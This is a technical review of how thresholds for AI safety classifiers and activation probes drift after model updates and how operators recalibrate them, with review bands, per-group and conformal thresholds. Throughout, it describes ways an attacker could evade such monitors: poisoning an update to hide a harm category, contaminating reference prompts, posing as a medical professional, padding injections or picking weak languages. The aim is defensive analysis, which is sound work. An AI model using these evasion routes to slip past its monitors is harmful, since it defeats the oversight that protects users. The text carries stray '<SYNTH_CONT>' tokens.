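The direction of an update matters more than its size. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety examples. The safety data moved the average benign activation by 51 units and Alpaca moved it by 29, where one unit is a feature's normal standard deviation. Along the probe's direction, the safety data moved it by about 2.1 units and Alpaca by 0.04. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target after safety training and 1.6 times after Alpaca.

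More training steps did not cause more damage, and both datasets had their largest effect at 25 steps. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact ratios could change with another random seed. The pattern is still awkward for operators, because a developer may well describe such an update as a small safety improvement.

### Restoring the false-positive rate

The simplest repair is to keep the benign prompts that set the original threshold, run them through the new model, and take the same quantile of the new scores. In the nine raw-prompt cases, Shire and Kim found that this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The method requires no new labels, but it requires the original prompts because their old scores can't be used to set a threshold for the new model.

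Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate, and recall becomes whatever the new model achieves at that rate. For the Mistral update on Aegis, recall had risen from 39.6% to 79.1% because the frozen threshold flagged many more prompts of every kind. After the reset, recall was 35.1%, slightly below its original value. In most other cases, it ended close to or above its original value, as expected after a shift and a stretch.

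*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) sets a new threshold after fine-tuning at the 95th percentile of only 100 benign scores, so sampling error alone could put the true false-positive rate between 2% and 11%.

An operator without stored prompts can use quantile transfer on unlabelled traffic. The operator measures the share of traffic that scored above the old threshold before the update, then sets the new threshold so that the same share scores above it afterwards. When attacks made up 1% of the traffic both before and after the update, Shire and Kim found false-positive rates between 0.98 and 1.09 times the target.

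Quantile transfer fails if attacks become more common in the meantime, because it raises the threshold to keep the share of flagged inputs constant. Suppose attacks are 1% of traffic, recall is 40% and the false-positive rate is 1%, so the classifier flags about 1.4% of inputs. If attacks rise to 5% of traffic and the operator still flags only the top 1.4%, recall cannot exceed 1.4/5, or 28%, even if every flag is correct. In the experiment, recall fell to between 20% and 23% on Aegis. With attacks at 25% of traffic, it fell to 5% or less.

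A third method adjusts the new threshold until it reproduces the old threshold's decisions on benign inputs. Shire and Kim attribute it to an anonymous October 2026 submission, *The Base Case*, which tested probes on successive versions of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B with a 5% target. Again, the probes' rankings held up across versions, but the old threshold no longer met the target. Matching the old decisions restored the target rate only if the benign inputs came from the population on which the operator had validated the threshold. An update can shift the scores of different kinds of benign text by different amounts, so matching decisions on one kind does not guarantee the target rate on another.

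Correcting a probe's inputs is riskier than correcting its threshold. A probe usually subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, and an operator can recalculate both on the new model. When Shire and Kim did this with a reference set that was half harmful, like the probe's training data, false-positive rates were 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. With traffic that was 1% harmful, they were 4.7 to 24 times the target. The likely reason is that the average of mostly benign traffic is among the benign inputs, whereas the training average was halfway between the classes, so subtracting the new average moves benign prompts towards the harmful side.

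All of these repairs depend on clean reference data. Replacing ten of 1,000 stored benign prompts with high-scoring harmful ones cut recall to between 0.6% and 1.7%. The threshold is set so that 1% of the stored prompts score above it, and the ten harmful prompts make up that entire 1%, so the threshold rises above the scores of nearly all other prompts.

A probe can stop catching some kinds of attack after a model update even if its false-positive rate is correct. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack worked in three of five training runs, while AUROC and an estimate of the false-positive rate both looked normal. Measuring recall on labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the change.

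### Quantisation and fine-tuning

The released updates barely changed AUROC, but fine-tuning can damage the ranking too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) mainly measures how AUROC changes when a frozen probe is applied to an updated model. It tests linear probes for harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse, using two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B.

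Duan trained five probes for each task at each of six layers and tested them under twelve kinds of update. Some combinations lacked a suitable public model, which left 2,520 cases. Five of the updates used quantisation, which stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer resources to run. The others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model's weights. In three of these, Duan merged the added matrices into the weights, and in one, called QLoRA, the underlying model was already quantised.

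| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantisation (8-bit or 4-bit) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
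| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, and it mostly preserved the activations too. Merging the matrices added during fine-tuning into the original weights made no real difference, so the damage came from the change in the weights, not from how the operator served the model.

The task mattered almost as much. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. The rate for personal information may be high partly because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to handle such information differently.

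For harmful prompts, median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. This comparison already resets the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, so moving the threshold cannot recover the lost recall without allowing more false positives. The estimate is coarse because each test set had at most about 150 benign prompts, and 1% of that is only one or two prompts.

Duan's results conflict with the near-constant AUROC that Shire and Kim found, even for LoRA. Shire and Kim report a median change of about −0.009 across their LoRA runs and call the difference unexplained. Design choices probably explain some of it, since Shire and Kim selected the best layer and averaged activations over tokens, while Duan read the last token at six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106, or 0.157 with weaker regularisation. Choosing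 the layer carefully may therefore preserve the classifier's ranking of inputs, although it did not keep the fixed threshold reliable.

### Repairs in order of cost

Duan tested a series of repairs, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Leave the probe alone.
2. Map the new activations back to the old ones, without labels.
3. Recalibrate the scores.
4. Train a small new classifier on a few labelled examples.
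5. Retrain the probe on a full labelled set.

For the second repair, the operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that approximately maps the new activations to the old ones. The operator then applies the frozen probe to A·h′(x) instead of h′(x). A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70.

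Of the 216 cases in this experiment, 105 needed no repair and the matrix fixed the other 111. For personal information, average AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Matrices fitted on wrongly paired prompts made performance worse, so the correct pairing of old and new activations mattered. In a separate check of 42 cases, probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This shows that the information was still in the model, but the old probe's direction no longer matched it.

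No case needed recalibrated scores, but the success criterion was based on AUROC, which nearly guarantees this result. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot change AUROC, so it could never have been the lowest-effort repair that worked.

Shire and Kim tested the same idea at a fixed threshold. After they mapped activations back with ridge regression, a standard way of fitting A, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. When they restricted A to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13 of 27. Realignment can repair the ranking, which is what AUROC measures, but an operator who uses it still has to measure the false-positive rate and may need a new threshold.

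Another approach is to give the probe inputs that change less when the model is updated. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference prompts, called anchors. After an update, the operator runs the anchors through the new model. The activations of prompts and anchors shift together to some extent, so the angles change less than the activations themselves. Probes using these angles lost less AUROC than standard probes after quantisation and fine-tuning of two Qwen2.5 models. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so this result does not show that an old threshold would keep its false-positive rate.

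### Simulated noise and real updates

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much more alarming result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a classifier for toxic comments on embeddings from Qwen models. Each embedding was the activation vector of a text's last token, rescaled to length 1. When they perturbed the embeddings slightly, the classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance, so no threshold could make it useful again. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so most of its errors still looked confident.

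Sahoo and colleagues simulated the drift rather than updating a model, and they acknowledge that real updates may move embeddings differently. They also describe the perturbation that caused the collapse, which had a magnitude of 0.02, as a change of about 1 degree, but that angle does not fit the random noise they describe.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of an embedding's 896 coordinates typically moves the embedding by 0.02 × √896, or about 0.60. Random noise is almost at right angles to the embedding, so it turns an embedding of length 1 by about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. The angle is this large because a typical coordinate of the embedding is about 0.033 in size, and noise of 0.02 is more than half of that.

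A change of 1 degree does fit a second kind of drift in the study, which adds the same vector of length 0.02 to every embedding. According to the study's formula, this shifts all the classifier's scores by almost the same amount, so AUROC should barely change. But Sahoo and colleagues report a collapse under every kind of drift they tried, which is hard to reconcile with their formula.

Real updates have moved activations by similar angles with far less harm. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's instruction-tuned model and a distilled model fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model.

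In a preliminary run, the average cosine between a prompt's activations before and after distillation was 0.79 to 0.96, or angles of about 38 to 16 degrees. Models fine-tuned only by reinforcement learning had a cosine of at least 0.9998, or an angle of about 1 degree at most. The probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.002 after reinforcement learning. In the main experiment, on prompts similar to the training data, it changed by −0.011 to +0.010 after distillation.

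| Source of the change | Typical angle | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.02 per coordinate (simulated) | 31° | about −0.35 |
| Distillation | 16–38° | −0.011 to +0.010 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | about 1° or less | at most 0.002 either way |

The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but the contrast fits the earlier analysis. Independent noise changes each prompt's score differently, which scrambles the ranking. A real update can instead move many prompts together, or in directions that don't affect the probe's score. The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

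Here too, probes with good AUROC produced many false positives at their default threshold. Tsatsos found that they flagged 29% to 42% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

### A new version of the classifier

When a vendor replaces the classifier itself, both the ranking and the scale of the scores can change. Suppose a new version ranks inputs exactly as the old one did but produces log-odds half as large. An input that used to score 0.90 now scores 0.75. A customer who keeps a threshold of 0.90 will flag only inputs that the old version would have scored above 0.988.

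Customers of hosted services may not control when the model changes. In the guide to its moderation models, OpenAI says it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that custom policies based on its category scores "may need recalibration over time." Customers who set their own thresholds on these scores therefore have to check them after an upgrade. They can instead rely on the yes-or-no flag that the service returns for each category, which leaves the threshold to OpenAI.

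As with a probe, the customer can set the threshold again using a stored set of benign inputs. If the new version ranks inputs better, recall at the new threshold should rise. Keeping the old threshold could hide the improvement or cause more false alarms.

Vendors could spare customers the work of resetting thresholds after each update by keeping the meaning of their scores constant. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method developed at Cisco AI Defense. For each release, the vendor scores a large benign sample and converts raw scores to a published scale on which a threshold of 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. A customer can then keep a threshold of 0.5 while the raw threshold behind it changes.

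Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud data and built the scale from 59,706 legitimate transactions. On other transactions, the false-positive rate was within 2.3% of its target, in relative terms, for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. At a target of 0.01%, it was 7.2% off, but that figure is based on 13 false alarms. The experiment shows that the scale fits new data from the same source, but it used only one detector, so it didn't test whether the scale holds across successive releases of a safety classifier.

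Berlin estimates that keeping the actual false-positive rate within 25% of a 0.1% target takes about 64,000 benign samples. Even then, the published rate would apply only to traffic like the vendor's sample.

A shared scale cannot compensate for a change in what the classifier counts as harmful. Shire and Kim left successive releases of Llama Guard out of their main comparison because the categories of harm had changed along with the model. If a new version adds a category, some inputs that were benign under the old policy are harmful under the new one. The customer then has to relabel the stored benign set before using it to set a threshold.

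## Thresholds that vary with the input or its context

As the first part explained, a threshold τ(x) that varies between inputs is equivalent to a fixed threshold of zero on a new score, s(x) − τ(x). It can raise precision and recall together only if τ(x) adds information about harm that s(x) lacks. Varying the threshold can also make sense if errors are more serious on some inputs than on others.

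Sometimes the equivalence is visible in the formula. *MoSEs* (2025), a detector of AI-written text, estimates a "conditional threshold" for each text by logistic regression:

P(label) = σ(Cβ − s)

Here C lists features of the text, β holds their learned weights, and s is the original detection score. The whole expression is an ordinary classifier that takes the score and the features as inputs, although *MoSEs* treats Cβ as the threshold.

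A developer can also include the context in the classifier's input. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible answer to a developer's question. Adding similar past cases to Jev's input generally raised its AUROC for harmful content on three datasets. Results at a particular threshold did not always improve, so the developer may need to choose a new threshold even when AUROC rises.

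### When a single threshold is best

Suppose a classifier gives each input an accurate probability of harm, using everything the system knows about the input's context. Suppose also that all misses are equally bad and all false alarms are equally bad. An operator nevertheless uses a threshold of 0.3 for casual questions and 0.6 for medical ones.

Suppose a system has a lower threshold for casual questions than for medical ones, so it flags a casual question with a 40% chance of being harmful and allows a medical question with a 50% chance. Swapping those two decisions keeps the number of flags the same but raises the expected number of attacks caught by 0.1 and lowers the expected number of false alarms by 0.1. The operator can make such a swap whenever inputs fall between two unequal thresholds, so no set of unequal thresholds can beat a single one.

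The argument requires scores to be accurate probabilities within each group, but scores can be accurate overall and still be wrong within groups. For example, half of all inputs that score 0.5 might be harmful, but the share might be 30% for medical inputs and 70% for casual ones. The operator should then set each group's threshold at the score where the real probability of harm reaches the same level. If a miss is worse in one domain than another, the thresholds should differ even when the probabilities are accurate.

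### An example with two groups

Suppose half of a chatbot's benign inputs and half of its attacks are medical, and the rest are casual. Scores in each of the four groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for casual benign inputs and 2.5 for casual attacks. Medical text scores one point higher on average, with means of 1 and 3.5. The operator allows 5% false positives overall.

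| Rule | Casual threshold | Medical threshold | False positives (casual / medical) | Recall (casual / medical) | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 2.34 | 2.34 | 1% / 9% | 56% / 88% | 72% |
| Group thresholds | 1.645 | 2.645 | 5% / 5% | 80% / 80% | 80% |
| Group thresholds, casual attacks treated as medical | 1.645 | 2.645 | 5% / 5% | 44% / 80% | 62% |

Setting a separate threshold for each group raises recall from 72% to 80% without increasing false positives. This has the same effect as subtracting one point from every medical score, which removes a score difference unrelated to harm.

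Attackers can erase this gain if they can choose their group. An attacker with a casual request might tick a box that says "healthcare professional", which raises the threshold without changing the text's score. The gain disappears once about 46% of casual attacks pass as medical. If all of them do, recall on casual attacks falls to 44%, and overall recall is worse than with one threshold. A disguise that also raises the score by a point, such as rewriting the request in medical language, would not help the attacker.

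Using a different threshold for each group also worsens detection if the groups do not really differ. If medical and casual inputs had identical score distributions, setting their thresholds one point apart would lower recall from 80% to 72% at the same overall false-positive rate.

Estimating several thresholds also takes more data. Splitting 10,000 benign prompts evenly across 20 domains leaves 500 per domain. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, only five prompts in each domain score above its threshold, and the relative sampling error in the false-positive rate rises from about 10% to about 45%.

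Setting a separate threshold for a group of inputs cannot help if the classifier does not score attacks higher than benign inputs within that group. Biswas found this when he adjusted ProtectAI v2's threshold for emails and tables.

### A reported gain in both precision and recall

Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, report that context-dependent thresholds improved precision and recall together. Their system has detectors for safety, the model's confidence, the limits of its knowledge, and whether a response suits its context. The threshold for each of these detectors is

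τ(c, u) = τ_base + α·sensitivity(c) − β·trust(u)

where c is the domain, such as medicine, and u is the user's history. A fifth detector, for repetitive responses, has a fixed threshold.

The system refuses if any of the four context-dependent scores falls *below* its threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. The safety detector's base threshold is 0.80, which rises by 0.15 to 0.95 for medicine and drops by 0.10 to 0.70 for creative writing.

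Sharma and colleagues compared this system with a static version that used 0.6 for every detector:

| | Static thresholds | Adaptive thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| False positives | 15 | 3 |

Judging by these figures, the test set was small. A precision of 0.75 with 15 false positives means 45 correct refusals, and a recall of 0.80 then means about 56 unsafe prompts. The same calculation for the adaptive column gives about 58. The adaptive threshold therefore caught only roughly ten more unsafe prompts and produced twelve fewer false positives.

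The static baseline was also weak. Sharma and colleagues did not tune the 0.6 threshold, and it may be a poor choice for some of the detectors. A fair test would use the fixed thresholds that perform best on separate data and compare recall at the same false-positive rate.

A bigger problem is that the printed thresholds do not explain why false positives on medical prompts fell from 15% to 2%. If medicine adds 0.15 to each base threshold, the four medical thresholds are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.85, all stricter than the static threshold of 0.6. Any prompt that these detectors refuse under the static rule would also be refused under the adaptive one, so the change can only add false positives.

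The contradiction would remain even if the system reversed the rule and refused prompts with high scores, because the higher thresholds could then reduce false positives but not raise recall on medical prompts.

Other parts of the system might account for the improvement. The trust term can lower a threshold, but Sharma and colleagues give no value for β, and it would have to subtract more than 0.35 to bring the medical safety threshold below 0.6. The repetition detector might also explain the improvement. It refuses responses that score *above* its threshold, which is 0.9 in the adaptive system and, if the baseline really used 0.6 throughout, 0.6 in the static one. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 would reduce false positives in every domain, but both values are fixed, so the reduction would not come from adapting to context.

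The lenient setting for creative writing is also an obvious target for attackers, because the system relies on a declared or inferred domain and a harmful request is easy to present as part of a story.

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) shows again how easily the direction of a threshold can cause confusion. Its filter replaces responses that score at or above the threshold, so the "strict" mode, with a threshold of 0.8, blocks less than the "mild" mode, with a threshold of 0.5. Without added safety instructions, 32% of the system's responses to benign prompts counted as harmful in strict mode, against 22% in mild mode. For malware prompts, strict mode had the lower rate, 38% against 44%, but that is a difference of only three prompts out of 50.

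### Sending the middle scores to a reviewer

A review band uses two thresholds. The system allows inputs that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a reviewer, such as a larger model or a person. The reviewer's judgement replaces the classifier's score, so a band can reduce both false positives and false negatives, but only if the reviewer separates harmful from harmless inputs in the band better than the classifier does.

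*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared a review band with a single threshold on 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe prompts, many containing alarming words. Jev guarded a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the single threshold, Jev blocked prompts that scored 0.5 or more. With the review band, it allowed prompts that scored below 0.3 and blocked those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the language model wrote an answer, and Jev judged it without seeing the prompt.

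With the single threshold, the system answered 2.4% of harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of safe ones. With the band, it answered 5.6% of harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of safe ones. These results do not show which design is better, because the single threshold was stricter. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the single threshold to 0.765, the system refused 4.0% of safe prompts, as it had with the band, but answered only 4.6% of harmful ones.

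They then tuned both designs for the same limits on refusals:

| Test | Safe prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered, one threshold | Harmful prompts answered, review band | Prompts reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned and tested on the same prompts, 4% limit | 4.0% | 4.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Tuned and tested on the same prompts, 10% limit | 10.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Tested on held-out prompts, 10% limit in tuning | 14.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0% |

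At the 4% limit, the band's advantage was five prompts out of 720. Some of this probably came from tuning three thresholds instead of one on the test data. The advantage vanished on held-out prompts. The tuning procedure had set the lower and upper thresholds to the same value, which left no prompts to review.

The reviewer was weak. In the original band, it blocked seven answers to harmful prompts and six to safe ones. It correctly allowed an answer to "What is suicide?", which the single threshold had blocked, but it blocked an answer about staging a massacre for a TV show. The reviewer judged the answer without the question, which may have made such mistakes more likely. The outcome measure is also imperfect, because an answer to a harmful prompt is not always harmful. In a manual check of 40 such answers from the unguarded model, six were safe.

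A better reviewer can make the band worthwhile. Kramár and colleagues paired a probe for cyberattack requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified prompts independently. They measured a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either, although the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped.

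Sending even more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because the probe's decisions on prompts with extreme scores were better on this measure than Flash's. The combination therefore worked because the two classifiers made different mistakes.

Review bands work badly if attacks score as confidently safe, a problem Biswas raised. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested Jev and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on 47,611 prompts, mostly injections, with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. To reduce missed attacks to 1%, each system had to send more than 91.8% of inputs for review, and the systems still flagged 40% to 46% of benign inputs.

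Much of this failure came from the reviewer's threshold. Lan and colleagues set it at 0.0527 to avoid misses, and at that threshold the reviewer flagged 98.6% of benign inputs in the calibration data. The detectors also gave many attacks very low scores. The attacks that the larger Prompt Guard missed scored about 0.01 on average.

### Domains and text length

Separate thresholds seem well suited to some known differences between domains. In Shire and Kim's tests, the encoder DistilBERT missed many injections in programming text and flagged too much harmless legal text. The first problem requires a lower threshold and the second a higher one, so a single threshold cannot fix both. Shire and Kim did not test separate thresholds for each domain.

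In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of separate decision rules. Their system, RouteGuard, sends each conversation to one or more of five specialised guard models, for areas such as cybersecurity and physical harm, or to none if it looks safe. They compared it with single guards trained on the same data, which came from a collection of 32,460 labelled conversations.

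The best versions of both approaches classified 89.2% of conversations correctly as safe or unsafe. RouteGuard was slightly better at naming the type of harm, with an average F1 of 71.0% across categories against 70.5%. With the smallest router, RouteGuard was less accurate than a single guard of the same size, at 86.3% against 87.4%.

RouteGuard did better on conversations from sources left out of training, where its accuracy was 87.1% against 84.8% for the best single guard. F1 for unsafe content was almost the same, at 66.3% and 66.1%. Although Mo and colleagues changed whole models, not just thresholds, and RouteGuard had the extra capacity of five specialists, the gain in basic safety decisions was small.

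Text length is a clearer reason to vary the threshold. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes an injection detector that scores short windows of a document and flags the document if any window exceeds the threshold. If false positives occur independently in each window at rate p, a document with N windows has a false-positive rate of 1 − (1 − p)^N. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows, so a 1% rate per window becomes 98% for the document.

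To keep the document's rate at α, the operator needs a rate per window of

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

If windows were independent, a 1% false positive rate per document would require a per-window rate of about 0.05% with 20 windows and 0.0025% with 402. Neighbouring windows resemble each other, so this calculation exaggerates the effect of length, and measuring false positives at each document length is safer. The failure on long documents comes from the threshold, since the detector's AUROC was still 0.998 for 2,000-word documents. But if the threshold rises with length, an attacker could pad an injection with harmless text to get a higher one.

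*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested length-specific thresholds on three detectors of AI-written text. A threshold set on 200-token texts gave one of them, Binoculars, a false-positive rate of 29% on 10-token texts. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought false-positive rates back to the 5% target on average, but the detectors were still unreliable because none reached 80% recall at any length up to 200 tokens.

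Length-specific thresholds can reduce false positives but also lower recall. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh text, used them to cut the false positive rate on 50-word excerpts from 5.6% to 1.5%. When such thresholds were applied to all inputs, recall for one language model's naturally short outputs fell from 69.3% to 61.3%.

### Categories of harm and strictness

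Many classifiers produce a separate score for each category of harm and flag an input if any score exceeds its category's threshold. This is equivalent to flagging when the largest value of s_k(x) − τ_k is above zero, where s_k(x) is the score for category k and τ_k is its threshold. False positives accumulate across categories. If each of ten categories has a false positive rate of 1%, the overall rate is 9.6% if the errors are independent and 10% if they never coincide, so an operator who can accept only 1% overall needs about 0.1% per category.

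Hand-written thresholds can leave gaps. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined how the social network's automatic moderation uses category scores from the company Hive. Some harmful posts scored just below a fixed threshold. Others scored near the maximum in categories for which Bluesky had no rule, which has the same effect as a threshold that no post can exceed.

A change in policy can also justify a different threshold for the same category. *FlexGuard* (2026) trains a guard model to give a continuous risk score and sets a separate threshold for each level of strictness. A looser policy permits some content that a stricter one prohibits, so the threshold should rise. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2% when the policy changed from strict to loose. *FlexGuard* had the highest average F1 and the highest worst-case F1, but its score was also newly trained,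 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the thresholds.

### Languages

Thresholds set in English often work less well in other languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on multilingual decisions and, for each, chose a confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy on English items. In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers doubled from 5% to 10%.

The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each language. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, using 1,000 requests, each in 51 languages, and commercial models that identify what a user wants, such as setting an alarm. The system acts automatically if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise passes the request to a person. This is not a safety task, but the thresholds work in a similar way.

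With a shared threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of English requests automatically but only 27% of Javanese ones. Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold to give a 5% error rate on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. Across three models, the share handled automatically was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. Separate thresholds could not remove this gap because the models' confidence was a less reliable guide to whether an answer was right in most other languages.

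The error rate averaged just over 5% but exceeded the target in about half of the tests, as expected when thresholds are set with no safety margin. In a smaller experiment with 83 labelled requests per language, the error rate exceeded the target in 17 of 51 languages with separate thresholds and in 12 with the English threshold. The English threshold happened to be cautious, and the test sets were small, but the result shows that poorly estimated separate thresholds can be worse than a shared one.

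Translating requests into English improved the scores themselves. At a common 5% error target, English's lead shrank from 18.0 to 6.7 points for Microsoft's model and from 18.9 to 10.8 points for Perplexity's. The change for OpenAI's model was too small to distinguish from chance.

Guard models may need different adjustments. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much outside English, while all the guards that blocked too little had fewer than 10 billion. It names separate thresholds and translation as possible remedies for the over-blocking, but tested neither. An operator who sets thresholds by language also has to consider that attackers can choose their language and will prefer the one in which the guard misses the most.

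### Individual users

People disagree about what is toxic, so a personal threshold can add information that is missing from a score based only on the text. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) collected judgements of social media comments from 17,280 people in the United States and compared them with scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. The single threshold with the best F1 was 37% accurate at matching people's own preferences about what to remove. Choosing the best threshold for each person raised average accuracy to 68%.

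Much of this gain is probably illusory. Each person rated only 20 comments, and their threshold was both chosen and tested on those ratings. The shared threshold was also a poor baseline. Its precision of 35% and accuracy of 37% imply that it flagged almost everything, although people wanted only about a third of the comments removed. A filter that removed nothing would have agreed with them about two-thirds of the time, nearly as often as the personal thresholds did.

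Thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. Grouping by age worked best, with a maximum accuracy of 44%. Differences between individuals within a group mattered more than differences between groups.

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) proposes using the posts each user flags to learn that user's thresholds for ten aspects of harmful content, such as insults and violence. The system relies more on population-wide information until it has enough ratings from that user.

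Letting users set the threshold makes sense for a filter on their own feed, but not for a jailbreak detector, since an attacker would choose to allow everything. A record of past behaviour is harder to fake than a preference or a claimed profession, but an attacker can still build trust with harmless requests or take over an established account.

### Unequal treatment

A single threshold produces different false alarm rates for different groups if their benign inputs score differently. In the two-group example, it flags 9% of benign medical inputs and 1% of benign casual ones. Setting a separate threshold for each group equalises the rates at 5%, but casual users then get five times as many false alarms as before.

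The thresholds that maximise recall can be unfair in the opposite direction. Suppose 90% of attacks in that example are casual and 10% are medical, while benign traffic remains evenly split. With an overall false positive rate of 5%, the highest recall is about 85%, with thresholds of 1.36 for casual inputs and 3.24 for medical ones. These flag 8.7% of benign casual inputs and 1.3% of benign medical ones. Keeping both rates at 5% lowers recall to 80%, so an operator has to decide how much recall to give up for equal false positive rates. Jang, Shi and Wang (2021) study the same kind of trade-off in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, choosing thresholds for demographic groups to balance accuracy against several measures of fairness.

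A classifier can score benign text differently depending on the dialect it is written in. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a toxicity model on posts in African American English and Standard American English and found a higher false-positive rate for African American English at every threshold. Raising the threshold for that dialect could equalise the rates, but the system would have to identify the dialect, and the higher threshold could only lower recall on toxic posts written in it.

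Trust scores create another inequality. Under the formula from Sharma and colleagues, the system can refuse a new user's prompt but answer the same prompt from someone with a longer record.

Sometimes a gap in false positives between groups comes from a few specific expressions. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. Eight of its 13 false positives on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark included for only some groups. Among sentences that differed only in the group named, the gaps in false positives mostly disappeared, but gaps in missed hate speech remained. A higher threshold for every statement about Black people would let through more hate speech to correct errors that mostly involve reclaimed slurs.

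## Thresholds with error guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set to choose a threshold that keeps one kind of error, on average, below a chosen rate. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any distribution of scores, as long as the calibration examples and future inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses a calibration set that is separate from the classifier's training data.

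### Setting the threshold

To limit false positives, an operator calibrates on benign inputs:

1. Freeze the classifier.
2. Score n benign inputs that played no part in training it.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold τ. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
5. Flag any new input that scores above τ.

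The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) writes the fourth step as a quantile at the level (1 − α)(1 + 1/n), slightly above the usual 1 − α.

The ten benign scores from the first part are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70. If α is 20%, then k = ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = 9 and the threshold is 0.55. A new benign prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 11 places when ranked with the other ten. The classifier flags it only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/11, or 18%. Without the correction, the operator would choose a threshold of 0.40, so that two of the ten prompts score above it. The classifier would then flag a new benign prompt that ranks in the top three, which has a probability of 3/11, or 27%.

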